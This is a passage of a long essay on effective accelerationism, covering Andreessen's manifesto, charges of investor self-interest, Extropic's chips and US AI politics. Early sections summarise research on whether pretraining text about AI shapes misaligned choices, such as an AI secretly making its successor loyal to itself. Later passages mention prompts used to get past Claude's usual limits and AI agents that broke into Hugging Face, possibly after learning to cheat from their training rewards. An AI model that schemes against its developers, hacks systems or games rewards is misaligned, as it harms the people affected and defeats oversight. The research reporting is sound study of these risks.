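The other half of the charge concerns training data. Companies train language models on huge collections of writing from the internet, including science fiction about murderous computers and essays about how AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on this writing might learn that AIs deceive people.

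Models pick up such stories. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations between Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which covered consciousness, Buddhism and hyperstition. When Shanahan asked it in a whisper to write about its situation, Claude produced a story about "Charlie", an AI that longed to speak freely while an organisation watched. Shanahan and Singler trace the model's imagery to sacred texts, science fiction and online communities. But Shanahan had first used prompts designed to get past the model's usual limits, and writing a story about a restless machine does not show that a model would behave like one.

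Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect on behaviour more directly. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. All four learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and differed only in what those tokens contained about AI:

- One version learned from ordinary web text.
- For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines.
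- The third had ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved badly. These made up about 1 per cent of its training.
- The fourth had ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AIs behaved well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. About two-thirds of the situations resembled ones in the invented documents. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

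| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving badly | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The second row is the best evidence for Verdon's charge, because the model made fewer misaligned choices when it was trained on less text about AI. But the filter flagged over 9 per cent of the main training text, and it removed general discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to the removal of those stories.

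The extra stories about bad AIs had less effect than Verdon's theory would suggest. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 is little evidence that the model was inclined to rebel. The stories made no difference on the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training, of the kind used to make commercial models helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the version trained on text about good AIs. The version trained on extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although they found that some other ways of adding such stories did lasting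 harm.

These results support improving training data much more than staying silent about risk. Adding good examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Developers can add the examples without asking anyone to stop writing about risk, and they still get most of the benefit if they do so in the last tenth of the model's initial training. The method lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

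The good examples were also quite unlike the cheerful forecasts Verdon recommends. Each put an AI in a situation where it could, for example, deceive people or avoid being shut down, and explained why it chose not to. The researchers based those situations on writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. If people had stopped writing about such dangers, the researchers would have had much less to work from.

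The models were small by current standards, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well for days as an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may also have learned to cheat from the rewards in their training, regardless of how their training text described AI. Verdon is right that writing about AI can affect how AI behaves, which gives developers a reason to choose training text carefully but gives the public little reason to keep quiet.

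### Cults and camps

In October 2023 the technology news site The Information published an article on e/acc headlined "It's a Cult". Verdon uses the same word for people who believe in AI doom. He told Hsu's colleague that laboratory leaders had used "this cult" to hire clever people, and that someone in Berkeley who stopped believing would lose all their friends.

E/acc resembles a religion in some ways. Its founders wrote of having faith in the process, and Verdon talks of "converting" people and says that former doomers write to tell him they were "saved" from depression and started companies. But a cult usually controls its members and makes it hard to leave, whereas anyone can add "e/acc" to a profile, argue with Verdon about what it means and delete it the next day. Verdon's point about friends is stronger where people live and work together, as many do in Berkeley, but people commonly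 lose friends over politics too.

Like "doomer" and "decel", the word "cult" lets people dismiss the other side without answering its arguments, but a belief can be true even if the people who hold it are fanatical.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people do not divide into the two camps these labels suggest. They focus mainly on another supposed divide, between researchers who work on present harms such as discrimination and those who work on future catastrophes. They list e/acc and d/acc among many other groups, and point out that people also disagree about open models, the power of AI companies and whether anyone can steer technology at all. Someone's view on one of these questions is a poor guide to their views on the rest. The three authors knew of no complete map of the groups.

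Their article argues from other people's research and includes no survey, but survey evidence points the same way. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their view is consistent, though an e/acc supporter could call them doomers and a doomer could call them complacent.

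Bristow and colleagues warn that the two-camp picture could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", which is e/acc's own idea applied to the argument about AI. If people believe there are only two sides, they will pick one and adopt the rest of its opinions. They will then meet fewer people with mixed views who could explain each side to the other. Verdon's method encourages this, because he set out to make the opposite camp as visible as possible.

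E/acc's online style may also reduce support for its goals. Fortune quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who wrote in October 2023 that "reactionary futurism" was accelerationist in tone but would slow progress in practice. He thought its contempt for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth.

Verdon told Hsu that he had always wanted the argument to move from thesis and antithesis to synthesis, and that it had now reached synthesis. He had come to a conference in Berkeley to talk to the doomers in person. He says he can often change people's minds when they meet him because they find him warm and polite. When Hsu's colleague mentioned the interview to someone at the conference, that person was alarmed that anyone would give Beff Jezos a platform.

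## Investors, Andreessen's manifesto and the charge of self-interest

Marc Andreessen already had a large audience when he began supporting e/acc. He co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and make their money from the few that grow enormously. In 2023 Andreessen wrote two essays that brought e/acc's conclusions to investors and politicians who were unlikely to encounter them in a newsletter about thermodynamics. Critics replied that the doctrine suits the people who profit from AI.

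### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published the first essay on the website of a16z in June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he was responding to a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington. He reasons that human intelligence gave people medicine, science and art, so a technology that adds to everyone's intelligence should improve almost everything. He then answers five fears about AI, of which he accepts only the last:

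- **It will kill everyone.** He calls this a category error. AI is code that people own and control, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".
- **It will ruin society with hateful or false output.** He is more afraid of the remedy, because whoever decides what AI may say could control much of public life.
- **It will take all the jobs.** He answers that there is no fixed amount of work. Cheaper goods leave people with money for other things, and producing those creates new jobs.
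- **It will make inequality much worse.** He thinks an owner earns most by selling to the whole world, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models.
- **It will help bad people do bad things.** He agrees, but says that the crimes are already illegal and that AI can help to prevent them.

Andreessen adds that the greatest danger is China winning the race for AI. He wants companies of every size to build AI as fast as they can, open-source AI to spread freely, and governments not to protect big companies from competitors.

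The toaster comparison is less convincing now, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not alive either, and they still pursued an objective their makers had not intended. His answer about jobs fits the past two centuries well, but he also applies it to an AI that could do any job. In the later manifesto he supports this answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour she can't spend on cases. But that depends on her hours being scarce. If a company can run another copy of an AI for 50 cents an hour, it has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

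### The manifesto

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on 16 October 2023. It has about 108 statements in 15 parts, many beginning "We believe", according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going for ever. He therefore sees slowing technology as destructive, and says that delaying AI causes deaths.

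Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus to show that markets share out the gains. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create, and Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate is an average for American business over half a century, and it doesn't subtract harm to outsiders, such as pollution. If AI created $10 trillion of value, a 2 per cent share would still give its makers $200 billion.

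Andreessen says that he is no utopian and that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto supports him. Andreessen wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and his list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and "statism". He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". But these terms also cover the work of many people who like technology, such as an engineer who manages risk by calculating how much weight a bridge can bear.

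Andreessen says that his enemies are ideas, not people. But he also says that people who hold those ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a word Nietzsche used for the bitterness of the weak, so he too attributes their beliefs to their temperament. The manifesto praises free discourse, but according to the Wikipedia article, Andreessen permanently blocked Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter when Patel published counterarguments.

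One passage of Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place", the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909. Its author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, helped to write the founding manifesto of Italian fascism ten years later. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. He also names Marinetti among his "patron saints". The borrowing is evidence of Andreessen's taste for struggle and conquest, but it doesn't make him a fascist, since he also praises liberal democracy in the same text and says that technology is open to people of every race and religion.

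Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the two founders answer listeners' questions about the manifesto.

### What he keeps from e/acc's founders

Much of the manifesto resembles Jezos and bayeslord's 2022 notes. Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence", says central planning is doomed to fail, praises variance, and treats intelligence and energy as the basis of progress. He also borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine".

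Andreessen leaves out the physics and the post-human aim. The founders say the universe favours growth, whereas he values growth because it makes people better off. His version is easier to test, since declines in income, health or life expectancy would count against it. He also says that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Land, however, expected the process to leave humanity behind. Andreessen uses Land's description of the machine but does not answer this forecast or explain why people would stay in charge once machines did most of the work.

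### The charge of a philosophical veneer

Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, made the best-known version of the self-interest charge in November 2023. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that e/acc and effective altruism both put a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's usual impulses. Her reasons are roughly these:

1. Each doctrine can justify almost anything its followers want to do. An effective altruist can take a job at a weapons company in order to donate the salary, and an accelerationist can call any new product progress.
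2. Both assume that extremely powerful AI is close. This draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers and artists whose work companies use without permission.
3. Accelerationists borrow terms from physics to impress readers who trust anything that sounds scientific.
4. The doctrines tend to make their followers rich. She asks where the billionaires are who adopted one and then decided that their fortunes were indefensible.

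The fourth reason fits e/acc better than effective altruism. White grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, and many of them support rules that would cost AI companies money. Following e/acc means funding startups, skipping charity and opposing regulation, almost all of which an investor would do anyway.

White also says that Andreessen wants to return to a time when the public admired technology founders and nobody got in their way. She points to his essays of 2011 and 2020, in which he already praised software and building. The essays support her claim that the impulses are old, but they are also evidence that he means what he says, because he held these opinions before AI became profitable. They may even be part of why he became a technology investor.

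### What a16z owns

Andreessen clearly has a financial interest in AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) lists four of the ten largest venture firms as investors in OpenAI or Anthropic, and a16z is one of them. The firm led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI three months before the June essay. It has since backed the French developer Mistral, Musk's xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. In January 2026 it announced more than $15 billion of new funds. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which develops its own AI models, when he wrote both essays.

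Andreessen did not hide that he invests in AI. He ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" AI engineers, and the firm's standard legal notice, with a link to its investments, appears below the manifesto. The manifesto itself doesn't mention his AI investments.

A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money. A ten-year delay to AI would ruin such a fund, even if it did society little harm. Because investors can lose only what they put in, a rule that prevents harm to outsiders costs them money and saves them little. An honest investor could therefore underrate AI's dangers without noticing why.

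### Verdon's chips

Verdon's interest is more specific. His company, Extropic, makes chips for AI systems that work with probabilities, as image generators do. Conventional chips suppress electrical noise and then do a lot of arithmetic to imitate randomness. Extropic uses the noise itself. Its basic component is the *pbit*, a tiny circuit that flickers between 0 and 1. In a network of them, the chance that a pbit is 1 at any moment is

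p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

where h adds up the pbit's own setting and the pulls of its neighbours. When h is 0 the pbit behaves like a fair coin, and when h is 2 it is 1 about 88 per cent of the time. Engineers adjust the pulls until the network settles most often into useful patterns, such as pictures of shoes.

Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) introduced an early test chip and a platform for trying it out. The next chip, Z1, is meant to hold 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 others, and to use less than one watt. Extropic said in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it had finished the design and would offer early access in 2027. It claims that the technology can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional AI chips "for the right workloads".

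That number comes from simulations. In July, IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) called the work basic research and said a commercial chip seemed years away. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claimed a gain of more than 100 times for models resembling transformers, which is also the company's own figure. No independent measurement of Z1's energy use seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

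Even if both figures are right, a whole system would save less than its best component, because Extropic proposes to divide the work between its chips and conventional ones. If 90 per cent of a system's energy goes on steps that Z1 can take over, cutting the energy for those steps by a factor of 10,000 would reduce the total only about tenfold, though that would still be a remarkable saving.

Verdon's politics would help sell such chips. He wants everyone to have a right to own computing power, and Extropic plans a small Z1 device for use outside data centres. But less regulation wouldn't always serve his interests. A cap on data centres' electricity use would hurt most of the industry but make efficient chips more valuable.

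Verdon's dealings with the government are more revealing, because there his doctrine and his interest conflicted. On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million to develop its chips and make them in America. The money would help pay for the first demonstrations of Z1 on standard AI tests. In the announcement, the company says that Silicon Valley was built on public-private partnerships, with the government as first customer and first investor. This is good history, but it is hard to reconcile with the founders' belief that markets choose better than officials. Verdon could answer that rivals would take the money if he refused it. Most companies reason that way, so critics look at what founders do as well as what they believe.

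### What AI executives write

If self-interest decided what people say about AI, its executives and investors should sound much alike. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people who run or fund leading AI companies and chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. He compared how far these texts expressed what he calls the *Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

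He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, counted them per 1,000 words, and gave double weight to the most important kinds. He then worked out two scores for each text:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti / (pro + anti)

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against it scores 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance. On the balance scale, 0 is wholly one-sided and 0.5 is even.

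The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the range was wide. Both of Andreessen's essays were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety strongly opposed it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine over time. In 13 texts the author admitted some risk, then justified it or proposed a technical remedy. Pérez-Urbina says the manifesto was the only text in which the author admitted no concerns. This is slightly unfair, since Andreessen calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people, though he immediately adds that abundance more than makes up for this.

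The scores measure attitude rather than accuracy, so rebutting a worry counts in the doctrine's favour even if the worry is mistaken and the rebuttal is excellent. Pérez-Urbina did the labelling himself, and two texts are very little evidence that anyone's views changed. He warns that a change of audience could explain the difference.

All seven authors stood to gain from AI but disagreed, which still counts against a simple version of the self-interest charge. It doesn't rule out a more careful version, because their interests also differ. A company that markets its caution to nervous customers gains from talking about risk, while a firm that funds hundreds of startups gains from dismissing it.

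### TESCREAL

Other critics trace e/acc more to older ideas than to money. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the movements share members, assumptions and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the race to build human-level AI grew out of them. Torres treats e/acc as a newer variant.

| Movement | Central idea | How e/acc compares |
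|---|---|---|
| **T**ranshumanism | Improve human beings with technology | Verdon welcomes implants and genetic engineering |
| **E**xtropianism | Expand life and intelligence without limit | Very close, and Extropic's name recalls it |
| **S**ingularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon transform the world | The founders write of a "technocapital singularity" |
| **C**osmism (modern) | Merge with machines and settle the universe | The founders want intelligence to reach the stars |
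| **R**ationalism | Learn to reason better, especially about AI | Many rationalists are e/acc's opponents |
| **E**ffective **A**ltruism | Use evidence to do the most good | E/acc parodies its name and rejects charity |
| **L**ongtermism | Give great weight to the far future | Verdon shares the timescale but not the caution |

The acronym describes e/acc's ancestry quite well, but it is little help in predicting policy. In *Asterisk* magazine in 2024, Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat groups that disagree as a single movement. Torres answers this kind of objection by saying that accelerationists and doomers are having a family quarrel, since both expect AI to bring either utopia or disaster. That is partly true, but Catholics and Protestants also shared many beliefs and still fought each other for more than a century. Knowing that the two camps are related doesn't help a legislator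 choose between the ban Yudkowsky proposes and the free hand Verdon wants.

Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. This is a good reason to ask transhumanists whom they mean to improve and who will decide. But it doesn't make their ideas false, just as Ronald Fisher's support for eugenics doesn't make his theorem on natural selection false.

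In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, the technology-policy writer Maréchal (2026) reports that some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting, and suggests they use another name. She mainly wants officials to stop ignoring the beliefs, which she herself ignored until 2025. She points out that SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and is worth over $2 trillion, relied on the claim that superhuman AI is near when it pitched to investors. She thinks politicians treat such forecasts as settled facts while politely overlooking the stranger ideas behind them, such as uploading minds and replacing humanity.

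This is useful advice, because officials should ask for evidence before they plan around a company's forecast. Maréchal's word "cult" is much less useful, since both sides already use it against each other. In June 2023, for example, Andreessen took Wikipedia's definition of an apocalyptic sect and inserted references to AI safety in square brackets. Maréchal also traces the belief that AI will transform work and politics to this worldview, but many people hold it because they have watched the systems improve.

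In *Science* in October 2025, Chinasa Okolo drew a more practical contrast between accelerationism and public-interest AI, which is designed around the public's needs. The difference matters when meeting those needs isn't profitable. A speech-recognition system for a language with 50,000 speakers, most of them farmers, might do a lot of good but never earn back its cost. Faster progress would make the system cheaper to build, but someone would still have to decide to build it.

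### How much does an interest matter?

An author's interests matter mainly when readers can't check the argument and have to rely on the author's judgement. Andreessen often asks readers to rely on his, and his manifesto has a list of people to read instead of notes and citations. Nobody can directly inspect the long-term risk from AI, so it is reasonable to discount the opinion of someone who has bet billions of dollars on the answer.

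Self-interest is also a reason to discount arguments from the other side. In the June essay, Andreessen borrows an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. He casts sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and company executives who would profit from rules that keep newcomers out as the bootleggers. He has a point. If a licence to train large models cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1 per cent of them on it, while a startup with $5 million in sales would need four times its sales. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers, as California's SB-1047 would have done.

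His evidence that bootleggers always win is weaker. He says that big banks captured the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and points to how much larger they are now. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis itself, and banks lobbied hard against parts of the law.

Andreessen says in the same essay that attacking people's motives is not enough, but he also attacks them, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, Andreessen is probably one too, since his firm earns its fees by investing in AI. Neither label is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

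Courts give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them, and readers can do the same. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Andreessen's opposition to protecting the largest AI companies also deserves some extra weight, because his firm owns part of one. Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced AI is harder to judge this way. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, but it could also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

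## Acceleration in American politics and the policymakers who object

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned against e/acc, which she called "effective acceleration", at a defence conference in California in December 2023. She linked it with Silicon Valley's old motto "move fast and break things" and said, "You can't break things when you are talking about AI." The motto is much better suited to a photo-sharing site, which a programmer can repair the same afternoon, than to software that helps run a power grid.

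Thirteen months later a new administration took office and did much of what e/acc's supporters wanted, though the movement may not have been the cause. Republicans have opposed business regulation for decades, and AI companies employ their own lobbyists. Better evidence of influence would be a policy that someone tied to the movement had drafted or campaigned for, or one that officials had defended with an argument specific to e/acc.

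### The reversal of 2025

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made "global AI dominance" the goal and gave officials six months to write a plan for it.

The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump that same month, partly because of his promises on technology, and Andreessen said after the election that he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida home. E/acc's best-known supporter therefore had access to the new president, but that doesn't show that he wrote the policy. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that other Trump allies were already drafting an AI order with "Manhattan Projects"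 for military technology. The phrase recalls a huge, secret government programme, which is very far from e/acc's ideal.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future. He also warned Europeans that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported. Andreessen had invested in Vance's venture capital fund, and Vance spoke at an a16z conference the month after the summit, where he called himself a member of two tribes, the techno-optimists and the populists. His populism explains why he promised in Paris that AI would not replace workers, which e/acc's founders never promised.

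The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations. It called on officials to speed up permits for data centres, encourage open models and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, all of which fit e/acc's aims. It also recommended testing advanced models for national-security risks, studying how they reach their answers, screening orders for synthetic DNA and enforcing limits on chip exports. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was by then a White House adviser on AI, but the main staff drafter was Ball, who favours some regulation of catastrophic risks. The plan reads more like a compromise than accelerationist doctrine.

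### The attempt to stop state laws

Congress passed little AI legislation, so states began writing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. a16z had supported it, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were also pressing for it. Investors had reason to want one set of rules, or none, whether or not they accepted e/acc's thermodynamic ethics.

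Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they judged too onerous. He made an exception for laws that protect children. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the threat's force depended on court rulings and on how badly states needed the money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, championed the order.

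E/acc's own theory gives little support to a single national rule on AI. Fifty states trying different AI laws closely resemble the competing "network states" that the founders suggested. Supporters of a national rule can answer that AI products cross state borders, so the strictest large state ends up deciding for everyone. This worry is reasonable, but it is an argument for uniformity, which the founders elsewhere regard as a danger.

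Trump may have been drawn to AI by the scale of investment rather than by philosophy. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* quotes an official who said that Trump became more interested when he saw the numbers, because a big car company might promise to invest $5 billion or $10 billion while AI companies could spend vastly more.

### Why the tech right is a different thing

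Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* separates effective accelerationists from the "tech right", in which it includes Sacks, Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both groups want fast development and light regulation, but the tech right is also nationalist. Its members want the United States to dominate AI and fear that rules would let China overtake it.

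The two aims lead to the same position on whether to regulate AI, but they conflict over who should hold the power. A country that dominates AI has created exactly the gap in capability that Verdon fears. One policy can still serve both aims, as the Action Plan's support for open models shows. Verdon wants open models so that no government can control what people run, while the plan promoted American ones so that the rest of the world would build on technology with American values.

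Sacks is somewhere in between. In August 2025 he wrote that the doomers' predictions had failed, since no model had pulled far ahead and several American companies were competing closely. Verdon reasons much the same way about rival AIs. But Sacks was pleased that the competitors were American, and he spent much of his time in office on keeping the country in the lead.

A government that regards AI as a national asset has reason both to deregulate companies and to give them orders, as Anthropic found in 2026. Verdon welcomes deregulation but objects to such orders.

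### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument became much louder after the Hugging Face incident. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio. Four days later Amodei published his essay on pacing AI. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

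Accelerationists had long said that people who wanted to slow AI didn't build anything, which became harder to argue when two of the leading AI companies wanted to slow it too. They could reply, as in Andreessen's bootlegger argument, that both companies were ahead and might want a slowdown to protect their lead.

Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Trump instead told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. That phrase sounds more like Beff Jezos than most from the administration's side, but people worried about oil and the climate were called doomers long before e/acc existed.

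On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Biden had also started with voluntary commitments, when seven companies made him promises about testing in July 2023, but three months later he issued an order with legal force. Trump had given no sign of wanting to issue a binding order.

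### Who posted about the "effective altruist country"?

The most quoted line of the dispute was that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", but its source is a little less certain than most people quoting it suggest. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) dates it to 16 September and attributes it to an X account "linked to" the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. An Economist leader, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, attributes it to the Pentagon.

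The account was probably @DoWCTO. Mother Jones (2026) identifies it as the "Department of War CTO" account and reports that in June it published a meme drawing on the QAnon conspiracy theory. Scribner's link shows that the same account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" by 15 September. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published two days later, includes another screenshot credited to the account. Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the department's chief technology officer, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The sentence therefore very likely came from an official account and matched what a senior official was saying on television, but it was a meme, not a statement of policy.

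The jokes, the enemy and the medium all resemble e/acc's, but they do not establish its influence. An official could have learned the style from Verdon's posts as Beff Jezos, or from Trump, who was insulting opponents on Twitter for more than a decade before e/acc existed. The slogan is also nationalist, whereas Verdon mocks effective altruists for measuring the wrong thing and probably would not object that they are insufficiently American.

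The attacks also treated a varied movement as a single lobby. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to charities that try to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. The philosopher Peter Singer answered the Pentagon's post in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), which cites the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell says it has directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of the movement's charity, but it does not settle the dispute over AI. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports a different complaint, that the administration was distracting people from a fear of AI that had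 spread well beyond effective altruists.

### What the objectors want, and why

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, objects to who gains from AI as well as to what it might do. In October 2025 his staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They got the figure partly by asking ChatGPT which jobs AI could do, so it is a poor forecast, but his argument about power doesn't depend on it. If a company replaces its workers, its owners keep the wages unless somebody makes them share. By September 2026 he was also warning of catastrophe. Brühl quotes him in *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* as calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Texas Public Radio reports that he wants an immediate pause until scientists have set safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a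 treaty with China.

He made that case at a Washington conference where Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also called for restrictions. Bannon wants a national regulator and a slower pace, but he would cut China off from American AI altogether. The two men could support the same pause but would disagree about nearly everything after it. The cutoff is Bannon's answer to the claim that America must hurry or lose to China, but it would work only if China could not make or smuggle what it needed.

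Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, bases his objections on work and religion. In a September 2025 speech he argued that the people building AI were pursuing a transhumanist project that would degrade ordinary workers and put a small elite in charge. That exaggerates the views of most engineers, but it fits Verdon's talk of successors rather well. That month Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems before companies could release them. Hawley has also tried to ban AI companions for children, after parents told senators that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. In his view the harm has already begun, so following e/acc's advice to wait until people understand the technology would leave those families without protection.

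California's legislators gave a narrower reason for regulating AI, that outsiders can't judge a risk only the developer can see. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for an alternative, and they advised him for this reason to make companies disclose more. The resulting law, SB 53 of September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which weakens the charge that such laws keep startups out.

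New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote it, argued that AI companies had already promised to have safety plans, and that a law would stop them from dropping those plans when a rival got close. His argument responds directly to the theory of competition, because a company that would prefer to run a test can do so without falling behind if its rivals must run it too.

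In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy delivered by AI, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Legislators reasoned that a patient in crisis needs somebody qualified who is answerable for the advice. A supporter of e/acc could fairly reply that many people can't afford a therapist and would have no help without a chatbot.

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Applicants usually can't tell why a program rejected them, so the Act makes companies responsible for checking these systems. Makers of the most powerful general models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. European officials also wanted one set of rules instead of 27 national ones. American companies make the same argument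 for overriding state laws, but the Europeans wanted their single set of rules to be strict. They have since had doubts about the timing, and most of the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or later.

Hawley's parents, the Illinois patient and the rejected job applicant would have the same complaints even if AI posed no risk of extinction. E/acc's arguments against doomers therefore don't address the concerns behind most of the AI regulation that governments have passed.

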